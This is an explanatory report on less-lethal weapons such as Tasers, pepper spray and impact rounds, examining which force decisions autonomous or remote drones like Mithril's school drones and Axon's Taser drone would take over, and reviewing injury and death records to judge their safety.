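# Delegating Less-Lethal Force Decisions to Autonomous Systems: What the Injury Records Imply

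## Less-lethal weapons and the decisions behind each use

Less-lethal weapons can injure or kill, but they are designed to stop or deter a person with a lower risk of death than a firearm. They include Tasers, pepper spray, tear gas, rubber or foam projectiles, and older tools such as the baton. Police officers use them during arrests and at protests, prison staff use them on detainees, and soldiers use them when they do police work.

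The people who wrote the rules for these weapons expected a human officer to judge the scene and answer for the result. An autonomous system would take over some or all of that judgment. Once switched on, it selects a person and applies force without a further human decision. Whether anyone should build, buy or permit such a system depends on how much harm the weapons do and which human judgments the system would replace.

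### The main types

"Taser" is a brand name commonly used for any conducted electrical weapon. The weapon fires metal probes connected to the handset by fine wires. Pulses of current through the wires make the person's muscles contract in an uncoordinated way, which prevents deliberate movement, and officers use the seconds this lasts to apply handcuffs. Officers can also press many models directly against the body, but this mode, called drive-stun, only causes pain. This account follows UN Human Rights' *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), which covers every weapon type described here.

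Chemical irritants cause pain in the eyes, skin and airways. Officers aim hand-held pepper spray at one person's face from up to several metres away, and the effects normally pass within about three hours. They use grenades or launched projectiles to release tear gas, usually a substance called CS, on a group.

Impact projectiles hit hard enough to hurt or disable a person, as a baton does, but from further away. Most have a broad or soft front that spreads the force so that the round does not break the skin. A sponge round has a plastic body and a foam nose, and a bean-bag round is a cloth bag holding about 45 grams of small metal pellets. *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a report on crowd-control weapons and health, reports more than 75 bullet and launcher types on the market and traces these weapons to sawn-off broom handles that colonial forces shot at rioters in Singapore in the 1880s.

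Stun grenades, or flash-bangs, disorient people with a burst of light and noise, usually to help officers make a dangerous arrest. UN Human Rights considers it unlawful to use one directly against a person, because it can cause burns and blast injuries.

### Why "less-lethal", and how much less

Official documents long called these weapons "non-lethal". The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on police use of force, for instance, urged states to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons". UN Human Rights avoids the term because any weapon can kill. The term was still in use in 2018, when a UN Human Rights Council resolution encouraged protocols for "non-lethal weapons" and added, in the same sentence, that even "less-lethal weapons" can put life at risk.

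"Less-lethal" is more accurate than the older term "non-lethal", but not much more precise. UN Human Rights defines a less-lethal weapon as one that, in expected or reasonably foreseeable use, carries a lower risk of death or serious injury than a firearm. This definition sets no maximum risk, so a weapon that killed one in fifty of the people it struck would qualify as long as firearms carried a higher risk. The same guidance bars weapons that present an "undue risk", but it defines undue risk as risk that the law does not accept, which leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

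According to *Lethal in Disguise 2*, there is still no clear, objective test that separates lethal weapons from less-lethal or non-lethal ones, and the agencies that buy the weapons usually decide. Most physical guidelines for impact projectiles go back to a 1977 pilot study in which the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratory tested rubber balls about an inch across. The laboratory concluded that severe damage became highly likely above 90 foot-pounds (roughly 120 joules) of kinetic energy.

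The threshold fails because kinetic energy, which is half the mass multiplied by the square of the speed, doesn't account for the projectile's size or shape. The report's example is birdshot, which hunters use and Indian police have fired at crowds. A pellet 3 millimetres across weighs 0.126 grams and leaves the muzzle at 365 metres per second, which gives it about 8 joules of energy. That is a fifteenth of the supposed danger level, yet birdshot kills at close range and blinds from further away.

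Energy per unit of area is a better guide than total energy to whether a projectile will go through skin. An inch-wide ball carrying 120 joules delivers about 24 joules per square centimetre of its cross-section. The pellet has far less energy but concentrates it on about 0.07 square centimetres, which gives well over 100 joules per square centimetre. This measure still leaves out how accurately the weapon shoots and how people handle it under stress. The label "less-lethal" on a data sheet is therefore weak evidence for someone who has to approve a weapon. Only the injury records can show how often a given type maims or kills.

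### One use of force, taken apart

"The officer used a Taser" sounds like one decision. It covers at least eight:

1. Is there a threat?
2. Who poses it?
3. Should the officer warn, wait or act now?
4. Which weapon, if any, fits the situation?
5. Where on the body should the officer aim, and from what distance?
6. How much force is enough: how many shots, how many seconds of current?
7. When should the force stop?
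8. What medical aid does the person need?

In an ordinary call, a woman rings the police because her brother, who has been unwell for weeks, is standing in her kitchen with a knife and will not put it down. When two officers reach the doorway, he is four metres away, crying, with the blade pointing at the floor.

The officers cannot tell from the knife alone whether the man is an imminent threat, which UN Human Rights defines as one reasonably expected within a split second or, at most, several seconds. He could cross the room in that time. The officers have to judge whether this particular man is about to do so, using his face, his answers and what his sister can tell them. He may be a danger only to himself. He may also not have understood the order to drop the knife. Mental illness, deafness and language barriers can all produce behaviour that looks like aggression.

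The second decision is easy while he stands alone. It gets harder if his sister grabs his wrist and they struggle over the knife. It may be the hardest decision of all at a protest, where officers must tell a few violent people from everyone around them.

Next, the officers can warn him or give him time. They might send the sister into the hall, step back and keep talking. UN Human Rights favours delay where it makes force less likely and endangers nobody. An officer could also put a Taser's red aiming dot on the man, which sometimes ends an encounter without a shot. But pointing a weapon and threatening to fire it is already a use of force under the UN guidance.

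If he walks towards them, the choice of weapon depends as much on the kitchen as on him. A sponge round has a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres, so it cannot be used here. Pepper spray needs ventilation, and the window is shut. A Taser suits the distance, but its spark can ignite flammable vapour, including the solvent in some sprays. Somebody would also have to notice if the gas hob had been left on.

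Aiming is also difficult. The Taser's manufacturer advises users to avoid the front of the chest near the heart when they can, but a man walking forward with a knife exposes that area. If the probes hit, he will probably fall onto a tiled floor with the knife in his hand, unable to break his fall.

Many Tasers cut the current automatically, often after five seconds, and officers should avoid repeated or prolonged shocks where possible. If a man with a knife is still holding it after the first five seconds, the officer must decide whether he is refusing to let go or has only just regained control of his fingers. Further force is unlawful once the need for it has passed. The man then needs medical care, because he has barbs in his skin and may have a head injury, a heart condition or drugs in his blood. The ambulance crew need to know which weapon the officers used.

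The early decisions matter most here, because if waiting works, nobody has to choose a weapon or an aim point. The officers also didn't make all eight decisions alone. Whoever bought their equipment had already limited the options for the fourth, and an engineer who set a five-second timer had made part of the sixth.

### Remote-controlled, partly automated and autonomous systems

If police used a small remote-controlled drone carrying a Taser in the same kitchen, an operator would aim and fire it from a distance, perhaps from a van outside. The operator would still make all eight decisions, but would see the man through a camera and could not sense the mood in the room or calm him the way an officer in the doorway could. One reason UN Human Rights gives for special limits on remote force is that distance is likely to substantially reduce the chance of assessing a situation and resolving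 it without violence.

In a partly automated system, software makes some of the decisions and people make the rest. The software might detect a knife, keep the weapon aimed at a man's thigh as he moves, or end the shock. The phrase "partly automated" doesn't distinguish between these very different functions. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a useful definition has to state which functions a machine performs by itself. One breakdown they use is a military sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They consider autonomous tracking of a target that a human has already identified much less fraught than autonomous finding. Their advice applies to policing better than the sequence does, because the sequence has no separate steps for warning, waiting or first aid.

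An autonomous system decides at least whom to act against and whether to apply force now. The US Department of Defense, whose definition Lundgren and Wood treat as the standard one, describes a weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no further action by a human operator. This definition expressly includes systems that a supervisor can override, so an officer in the hallway with a stop button is supervising an autonomous weapon. A weapon is also still autonomous if a person wrote its targeting rule in advance, for example "anyone holding a blade within five metres". The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft for a possible international instrument by the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), likewise includes systems for which a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

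### What the word "lethal" leaves out

That group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, so it is uncertain at best whether it covers an autonomous Taser. The definition that the experts agreed in 2026, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Under the earlier draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, a lethal system still meets the definition even if someone can use it to injure people or destroy objects without killing. This would cover a robotic machine gun aimed at people's legs, but it is much less clear that it would cover a drone designed to avoid killing. The chair of the talks had also removed a passage that defined "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

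A "lethal" system can mean one built to kill or one capable of killing. The first reading excludes the Taser drone and every other system discussed here, while the second includes the drone and much else that nobody had in mind. Lundgren and Wood object to the 2026 wording for this reason, because a weapon that attacks only equipment can still cause deaths when debris lands on an inhabited area. A government that wanted to keep an armed police robot out of the discussion would presumably choose the first reading. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 talks left open whether any future measures would be binding, so a government may not need to make that choice for some time.

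The adjective also has a problem more basic than drafting. Lundgren and Wood point out that lethality generally depends on how a thing is used, not on the thing itself. A household hammer can kill, and high explosive kills nobody if it hits only empty equipment. They therefore prefer to call systems "designed to be less lethal", which describes the intention without implying anything about the outcome.

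The harm a less-lethal weapon can do depends on how it is used. UN Human Rights counts a firearm, such as a shotgun, as a less-lethal weapon while it fires less-lethal ammunition. Tear gas used to clear a street can asphyxiate people in a closed cell. *Lethal in Disguise 2* describes how a slight error in distance or aim can make a supposedly less-lethal impact projectile lethal, even when the shooter follows the protocol. Firing from farther away slows the projectile but makes it harder to hit a particular part of the body, so it does not reliably solve the problem. Indian rules set a minimum distance of 50 metres for birdshot, but pellets can still penetrate an eye beyond that.

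A round's design determines its weight, nose material and muzzle velocity. The rest of its lethality depends on the fourth, fifth and sixth decisions on the list, which are among those an autonomous system could make. A police force that approves a sponge round because few people have died from it is relying on the distances and aim points that human officers chose. If a machine chooses different ones, the same round may have a different death rate.

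## Establishing which decisions a system would take over

Before approving an armed drone or launcher, a buyer has to find out which of the eight decisions its software makes. The product's label doesn't reliably show this. For example, the OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the drones at one Florida school "AI-powered". Human pilots fly those drones, and the AI is in a separate gun-detection system that the school district already used.

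It is more useful to ask, for each decision, who or what makes it and on what information. A buyer should also ask what happens if the human does nothing. A person is deciding if the weapon then holds its fire, but if it fires after a countdown, the software has decided and the person can only object.

### The school drones made by Mithril Defense

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes drones to confront a school shooter before the police can. Many reports call the company by its product's name, Campus Guardian Angel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reported that at least nine schools were due to get the drones in 2026: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Georgia had not chosen its five schools by late July.

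Deltona High School, near Orlando, was the first to install the system. WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* describes 13 boxes there, each holding three drones, in places such as the cafeteria and the gym. The company picked a few strategic spots rather than trying to protect the whole school.

A school staff member raises the alarm with an app or a panic button. Pilots in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from Florida, then fly the drones through the building by video. The drones can flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram a person at up to 60 miles an hour. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. It has tested the drones in simulations, but nobody has used them in a real shooting.

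Company statements and press reports give this picture of who decides what:

| Decision | Who or what makes it | What a buyer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a threat? | Staff raise the alarm; gun-detection software can also alert the company | Can drones launch before anyone has checked the alarm? |
| 2. Who poses it? | The team in Austin, from cameras and calls with teachers | Does software mark a suspect for the pilots? |
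| 3. Warn, wait or act? | The pilots, who first order the person to drop the gun | When may they skip the order? |
| 4. Which weapon? | The pilots, from what the drone carries | Who wrote the order of escalation? |
| 5. Where to aim? | The pilots | Does any software correct the aim? |
| 6. How much force? | The pilots | What limits the number of shots or the ramming speed? |
| 7. When to stop? | The pilots, once the person surrenders or is shut in | How does a person surrender to a drone? |
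| 8. What medical aid? | People at the school | Who tells the ambulance crew what hit the patient? |

People appear to make all eight decisions, except that software can raise the alarm, so this is a remote-controlled system with a partly automated first step. In ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026), Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL who helped found the company, says the gun detector gives his team "a location and a picture of the guy". The software thus proposes an answer to the first two decisions, though it orders no force, and a pilot who receives a picture of the supposed gunman no longer looks at the scene with an open mind. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the shooter, especially after a false alarm.

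The company also decides what counts as a threat. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, said the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if one of the students pulled a knife. Knife threats are much more common than mass shootings, and they raise most of the same difficulties as the case of the man in the kitchen.

It is harder to establish who approves the force. According to The Washington Times (2025), only a sworn school district officer may authorise any use of force against a shooter. Yet Georgia intends to test the drones in schools with and without resource officers (police stationed at a school). In *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025), Marston said that the company could act by itself while police were on their way, and that its lawyers were still working out who would take responsibility for using the weapons. These statements may be compatible,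 because a district officer could watch the video from elsewhere and approve each use, or sign a standing permission at the start of the school year. Only in the first case does the officer make a judgment about a particular person, so a buyer needs to see the written procedure.

Officers also have very little time to give approval. The company aims to respond within five seconds, confront the shooter within 15 and disable them within 50 or 60 (the figure varies between interviews). That leaves ten seconds between response and confrontation to fly there, find the right person and get an officer's consent. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes an 11-person team in which one member tracks the threat, a commander directs the pilots to it, another chooses camera views and four people fly. The pilot who fires therefore often relies on a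 colleague's identification.

The drones will lose some of those seconds in real buildings. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reports that they cannot fly through closed doors, and that several teachers may press their alert buttons at once, which makes the attacker harder to locate. If the company misses its response-time target, checking the person's identity will be the easiest step to shorten.

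The most forceful weapon these drones have is their own impact. The Washington Times reports that each weighs four to six pounds. At 60 miles an hour, a drone of that weight carries roughly 650 to 980 joules, five to eight times the old 120-joule danger level for projectiles, though a drone has a much broader front. But The Droning Company's *Drones May Stop School Shootings* (2025) describes metal tips on each drone for breaking windows, so a buyer should ask whether those tips are still there when the drone hits a person. Marston told Magill that the team would apply its "effects" until the shooter surrendered or hid somewhere out of reach. A person with pepper gel in their eyes and a siren beside their head may not be able to surrender in a way that is recognisable on camera.

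Florida plans to evaluate its pilot programme by reviewing violent incidents, measuring response times and asking parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. Response times and feelings of safety don't show how often the team picks the wrong person, and there will probably be no real attack to study at a few schools over a year or two. Drills could measure how often this happens if many of the alarms were false and some of the people in the corridors were armed officers in plain clothes. The digital-rights group EFF says the demonstrations it has seen online mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins.

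### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it was developing a drone armed with one, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. It planned a larger role for software than Mithril has described. Government Fleet's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) reports that Axon's engineers were developing targeting algorithms to help operators aim. An authorised human operator would make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it.

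So the operator kept the third of the eight decisions and shared the fifth. The second is less clear. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* quotes a company video in which Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that the drone "together with the operator" could help identify the threat. An aiming aid can influence which part of the body the probes hit and, when two people are struggling in a doorway, may also influence which of them gets shot.

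Smith had described a faster version in a 2019 book, which The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) summarises. In a fictional attack on a daycare centre, an algorithm detects gunfire, a drone drops from its mount, and a second algorithm scans for muzzle flashes. Police then fire the Taser remotely, all within two seconds of the first shot. The officer would have only part of those two seconds, which is too little time to assess the room, and could do little more than confirm what the software had found.

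Axon's AI Ethics Board, a group of outside advisers, had spent more than a year on a narrower proposal called Project ION, which would have given police a Taser drone for cases in which approaching a gunman would endanger officers. The board quickly ruled out crowd control and border patrol but took the remaining case seriously. Police members described people who had been shot and might have lived if officers had had one. The board voted eight to four against even a pilot project. According to The Record, its concerns included that the drone would increase the use of force overall and that distance would be dehumanising. Some members also doubted that 18,000 American police agencies of very uneven quality would all use the drone properly.

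The board had never considered putting the drones in schools, and nine of its 12 members resigned after the announcement. In a report the following January, former members recommended that a human always decide whether a drone applies force.

Axon paused the programme, and Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement carried by Government Fleet. In 2023 the company told The Markup that it was still exploring the concept but had shipped no Taser drones to customers. Quartr's *Axon Enterprise (AXON) TD Cowen's 54th Annual Technology, Media & Telecom Conference*, a summary for investors, still lists Taser-equipped drones among the company's research ideas.

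*Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Axon struck a $1.2 billion deal in November 2026 to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. The deal would give a future Taser attachment a ready market, though it doesn't show that Axon will arm the drones. EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on the ethics of such companies than on legislation.

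### Riot drones, a launcher in Hebron and automatic tear gas

Armed police drones are older than either company's plans. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, listed several in his 2014 report to the General Assembly, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. They include the South African Skunk, a crowd-control drone, and an American drone in development that would fire an 80,000-volt dart at intruders. Another American model, the Shadowhawk, could carry grenade launchers, a shotgun or a Taser with a range of 100 feet. The descriptions give voltage and range but don't specify who picks the target.

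The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that the Israeli army had installed a remote-controlled launcher in the West Bank city of Hebron. The weapon, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds. Its software tracks targets, and the company's chief executive said that a human selects both the target and the ammunition. By that account, software does much of the aiming, while a soldier makes the second and fourth decisions from a screen.

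The most autonomous device on Heyns's list is also the simplest. VDI Technologiezentrum, a German organisation, had developed a system that releases tear gas when someone ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. It needs no artificial intelligence. The installer decides in advance that crossing a line is a threat, and the device then warns, waits and releases the gas without human approval. A deaf man, or a lost child who cannot read the sign, would count as having ignored the warning. Under the definition used here, this system is an autonomous weapon, while the "AI-powered" school drone is not.

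None of the deployed weapons described here is known to fire at people without human approval. The tear gas system comes closest, but Heyns reported only that it had been developed and did not name a site that used it. He also wrote that autonomous weapons were not yet in use anywhere, but that statement is twelve years old. A tear gas dispenser on a perimeter fence would attract far less press attention than a drone in a school, so the lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring.

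### The case for handing decisions over

The most obvious argument for using drones is speed. Marston says that most of the shooting in a school attack happens in the first 120 seconds, and police usually need minutes to arrive. In Uvalde, they waited more than an hour after arriving before they entered the classroom. A drone already in the corridor could save lives before police reach the attacker.

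However, most of this gain comes from storing the drone in the building, which also helps a remote pilot. Letting software decide to fire saves only the seconds a person would spend looking and approving the shot. Those seconds could matter if the video link failed or the attacker was firing continuously, but they matter much less if the drone is waiting outside a closed door.

A machine also has no life to protect. An officer facing a knife may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a drone can wait at the risk of being damaged. Axon's published principles reflect this by requiring operators who are not in immediate danger to de-escalate whenever possible and use the minimum force necessary. The company estimated that a drone could have replaced a gun in 57% of the fatal police shootings in a *Washington Post* database. It did not share the analysis with The Markup, so outsiders cannot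 check whether a drone would have arrived in time or worked.

Here too, remote control already provides the benefit, because it keeps the operator at a safe distance. That distance may also make force easier to use. The former Axon advisers warned that people become figures on a screen and that each member of a team can feel less responsible. Full autonomy might make the first problem worse, because nobody would have to look at the screen at all.

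Consistency is a better argument for automation. Software can enforce the same minimum distance and maximum shock every time, even at the end of a bad night shift. It would also apply those limits in the badly run police departments that worried Axon's board. But a mistake in the software would be repeated just as consistently, in every department that bought it. A buyer can get much of the benefit without letting the software decide to fire. For example, a weapon can be programmed not to fire at a person two metres away but still leave the decision at ten metres to an officer.

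The last main advantage is complete records. Axon proposed an audit trail for each use of its drone, with sound, video and operating data for an oversight committee to review. This record would be far better than an officer's recollection, provided the committee gets the data. But a remote-controlled weapon can keep the same log. Of the four arguments, only speed gives much reason to remove the human from the decision to fire, and then only in attacks where a few seconds matter.

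### A virtual-reality test of robots against school shooters

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a robot could slow an attacker. The experiment used data from 150 male university students and staff, with an average age of 23.5. Each played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, where two students carried out a massacre in 1999. They had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as they could.

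Two autonomous robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way. They carried no pepper spray or Taser and could only distract. In the "aggressive" conditions a robot raced to where its software predicted the shooter would be five seconds later. In the "passive" condition it followed five metres away. Some robots added flashing lights and a siren, and some added puffs of smoke as well. The design called for 30 participants in each of five groups, and the main outcome was the number of victims:

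| Condition | Average victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive robot, no added distraction | 32.1 |
| Aggressive robot, lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most intrusive robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot, a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.001). The reduction across all robot conditions combined was 25.5%, which was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold after correction (p = 0.057).

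Smoke seems to account for most of the reduction in victims. Adding it to an aggressive robot with lights and a siren cut the average from 29.2 victims to 18.8, while the lights and siren alone made no significant difference. Participants spent about 10% of the time looking at the aggressive robot with smoke, slightly less than at the one with only lights and a siren, so the smoke probably helped by hiding the victims more than by drawing attention to the robot. If so, smoke dispensers in the ceiling might achieve much of the same effect without having to identify anyone. Smoke could also slow people trying to escape, which the study did not measure.

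McClurg describes the no-robot comparison group in one place as coming from a previous study and in another as part of this one. If those 30 men took part in the earlier study, they were not randomly assigned to their group, and other differences between the two studies could explain part of the 46.6%. This problem does not affect the comparisons among the robot conditions.

A larger sample would not remove the limits of role-play. McClurg cites earlier work in which men playing shooters matched real ones on shots fired, accuracy and number of victims, but that comparison involved no robots, so it cannot show how a real attacker would react to one. A participant who wants to finish a paid task may find a robot annoying, while a real attacker might panic, ignore it, or shoot at it and hit someone behind it. The simulated robots also had no faulty sensors or delays, and they received the shooter's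 position from a camera system that the study assumed would work. Because there was always a shooter and the robots always knew who it was, the experiment could not test the second decision on the list.

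## Reading the records of Tasers, sprays and other weapons used on individuals

The basic figure in a safety record is the injury rate, which is the number of injured people divided by the number exposed to the weapon. For weapons that police use on one person at a time, the broadest collection of rates is *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025), by forensic pathologists in Copenhagen. They screened 2,489 articles and kept 19 that linked injuries to a particular type of force in real police work. These articles cover 117,789 incidents, and 22 of their 26 data sources are American.

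The researchers rated nine articles as high quality, which meant that an article covered every case in a defined place and period and was open about how it identified injuries. For each type of force they then averaged the injury rates, giving more weight to articles with more incidents:

| Type of force | Lowest and highest rate in any article | Weighted average, all articles | Weighted average, high-quality articles |
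|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 2.3–74.5% | 20.2% | 6% |
| Taser | 0–75.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Physical force | 11–78% | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| Baton | 3.8–80% | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 4–100% | 43.4% | 95.7% |

Pepper spray has the lowest injury rate and the Taser the second lowest in both sets of averages, but the order of the other three differs. Physical force (holds, takedowns and blows) has the highest average across all articles and a middling one in the better articles. The 95.7% for dogs comes from a single article, in which 85.1% of people had mild injuries and 10.6% had moderate ones, so it mostly reflects how often police dogs cause mild injuries.

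### Why Taser rates run from 0 to 75.6%

Much of the spread in reported injury rates probably comes from differences in what gets counted. Suppose officers fire Taser probes at 100 people. All of them have small puncture wounds, 20 also have bruises or grazes from falling, and one of those 20 has bleeding inside the skull. The injury rate is 100% if punctures count, 20% if they don't, and 1% if only serious injuries count. If officers aimed Tasers at another 300 people without firing, and their department logs those as Taser uses, the 20% rate drops to 5%.

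Nielsen and colleagues found that only two of the 19 articles made clear that they did not count probe punctures as injuries. It was often unclear whether drawing or aiming a Taser counted as an incident, and whether "an incident" meant one encounter, one person or one application of force.

Police officers supplied most of the data by filling in mandatory forms. An officer can see a broken nose but not a slow bleed in the brain. In two articles, doctors reviewed the police data together with medical records, but an article could earn the high-quality rating without such a review.

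The choice of what to count as an injury also affects the comparison between weapons. Pepper spray can have a 6% injury rate only if the people filling in the forms left out its intended effects. That may be reasonable, but it makes the 6% for spray and the 26.8% for Tasers less comparable than they look.

When officers use several weapons on one person, it can be impossible to tell which caused the injury. In one large British dataset, the injury counted against every weapon used. For example, if officers sprayed, shocked and then struck a man, and he ended up with a broken rib, the injury would appear under all three weapons.

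Injury rates also depend on whom officers use the weapon on. A department that uses Tasers on people it would otherwise have wrestled to the ground will probably record fewer injuries than one that saves them for armed people on drugs, even with the same weapon. An autonomous system would choose people in its own way, so neither department's rate would apply to it.

The choice of comparison group can even reverse a result. In three of the four articles that compared Tasers with all other force together, the risk of injury was 65 to 87% lower with the Taser. But an article that compared the Taser with each alternative separately found that injury was 1.65 times as likely with a Taser as with physical force, and about three times as likely as with pepper spray. Nielsen and colleagues call their evidence weak, and that seems right. Their figures support a rough ordering in which spray is the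 least likely to injure, but a buyer should not treat 26.8% as a property of the Taser in a risk assessment.

### Severity in 17 American police agencies

A puncture and a fractured skull both count as one injury, so the rate matters less than how serious the injuries are. Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024), in *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, separated injuries that led to hospital or death from the rest. They used records of 2,348 incidents from 17 US agencies between 2015 and 2019:

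| Weapon | No injury | Injury without hospital | Hospital or death | Hospital or death, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 73% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| Taser | 56% | 33% | 11% | 13% |
| Baton or projectile | 27% | 50% | 24% | 16% |
| Police dog | 18% | 32% | 50% | 37% |

In the last column, the researchers tried to correct for differences in who each weapon was used on. They built a statistical model of the outcome from the weapon, officer, civilian, situation, agency and year, then used it to predict what would have happened if officers had used the same weapon in every incident. Batons and projectiles look less dangerous after this adjustment, presumably because officers had used them in worse situations. Pepper spray still has a clear advantage over the Taser.

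The adjustment can use only what the agencies recorded. The agencies were also atypical, because the 99 that the researchers approached all had at least 100 officers and ranked in the top fifth for shootings by police. Of these, 26 agreed to take part, and 17 had complete enough records for the main analysis. Nielsen and colleagues gave the study the lower quality rating in their review, so they counted its 44% Taser injury rate only in their wider average.

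The 11% for hospital or death is much higher than some other estimates. *Removal of an Embedded Taser Probe in the Glans Penis*, a surgical case report, cites a rate of 0.25 to 1% for emergency visits or hospital stays. *Thoracic Compression Fracture as a Result of Taser Discharge* (Tyagi, Gill and Felton, 2017) summarises a study of 1,201 people in which Bozeman and colleagues found significant injuries in three (0.25%). Two had bleeding or bruising inside the skull after a fall, and one had a breakdown of muscle tissue.

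Part of the gap arises because people may go to hospital without being badly hurt, for example to have a barb removed from an awkward place. But the 0.25% also leaves out two people in the same study who collapsed and died, one five minutes and the other 20 minutes after the shock, because a medical examiner decided that the Taser had not contributed. Petersen and colleagues recorded three deaths, two after Taser use and one after the use of a police dog, too few for a reliable death rate.

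Pepper spray can do serious harm too. Nielsen and colleagues mention reports of laboured breathing, a racing heart and fluid in the lungs. The good record in the 17 agencies comes mostly from hand-held cans, used by officers standing close enough to notice if the person stopped breathing. A school drone that sprays pepper gel and can then ram the same person is a different weapon, so its makers cannot use the 2% figure as evidence that it is safe.

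### How a Taser injures people

A Taser can injure through its current, through the impact of its probes, and through the fall that follows.

A Taser's current can break bones even if the person doesn't fall. Tyagi and colleagues treated a healthy 23-year-old prison employee who had volunteered for a demonstration. His trainers attached leads to his shoulder and ankle and ran the current for the usual five seconds. The muscles along his spine apparently contracted hard enough to crush three vertebrae. The doctors found only two earlier cases like it, so this is rare, but the weapon is supposed to be safe for people like him.

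The Taser's effect on the heart is the most disputed. Zipes (2014), a cardiologist, argued that the Taser X26, then the most widely sold model, can cause cardiac arrest, and the journal published a reply by Kroll and colleagues alongside his paper. In *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)*, the Cologne cardiologists Ackmann and Steven (2024) took a middle position, judging the overall safety profile good, with rare effects that can be severe or life-threatening.

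A Taser's barbed probes can pierce an eye, break a finger bone or puncture the lining of a lung. *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022) reports that the TASER 7 probe is heavier and faster than earlier ones and may go deeper into the body. After early trials of the TASER 10, Axon raised the probe's launch speed from about 53 to 62 metres per second so that it would get through clothing. If the probe's mass stayed the same, its energy rose by more than a third. Most of the articles in the Copenhagen review do not name a model, and those that do concern the X26, which Axon stopped selling in 2014, or older weapons.

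Falls cause many of the worst Taser injuries. When the two probes land more than about 23 centimetres apart, the person stiffens and falls. Stanley Downen, a 77-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, was wandering the grounds of his veterans' home in Montana when an officer shocked him. He hit his head on the pavement and later died. The officer testified that he had not read the manufacturer's warnings about elderly people and falls. To avoid this kind of death, a machine would have to assess the person's age and the ground under them as well as the threat.

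If the probes land less than 23 centimetres apart, the shock mainly causes pain and the person can keep moving. On older models the lower probe angles downward in flight, so the gap is smallest at close range, where an attacker is most dangerous. APM Reports (2019) found 258 cases in three years in which police shot someone dead after a Taser failed to subdue them. A table of Taser injuries does not include these people, though some of them might have lived if the officers had chosen differently at the start.

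### Experiments on healthy volunteers

Because police records are so messy, researchers have also shocked volunteers under controlled conditions. Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 such experiments in *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*. They concluded that the current does not seem to cause serious health problems, especially when exposure lasts no more than 5 to 15 seconds, and that the risk is low if police follow the same guidelines as the experimenters.

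The Taser experiments differed from police use in the field. In 27 of the 33, the participants included police or other law enforcement officers, who are fitter than most people and knew they would be shocked. The researchers often clipped the wires to participants instead of firing darts at them. No participant had just run from the police or taken cocaine, though a few studies tested exhausted or drunk volunteers and found no clinically important changes. Baliatsas and colleagues rated 22 of the 33 experiments as having a higher risk of bias, mainly because of small or poorly chosen samples. Nineteen of the experiments had fewer than 30 participants.

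Several results matter more for an automated weapon than for an officer whose Taser has a five-second timer. In one study, volunteers could not breathe in normally while the current was on, and recovered when it stopped. Another study tested four patients with implanted heart devices. The implanted defibrillators registered the Taser's pulses as a dangerously fast heartbeat, but did not deliver a shock because the pulses ended after five seconds. Pulses from an experimental Taser, which was never approved for public use, took control of one participant's heartbeat.

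Other volunteers were worse at learning and remembering words for up to an hour. A person in that state may not understand an order the first time, and a machine programmed to treat silence as refusal could then shock them again.

### Counting the deaths

Reuters tried to count every American who had died after police used a Taser on them, and by August 2017 it had found 1,005 (Carrier Management, 2017). The total later reached at least 1,081, including 49 people who died in 2018, according to VOA's *Factbox*.

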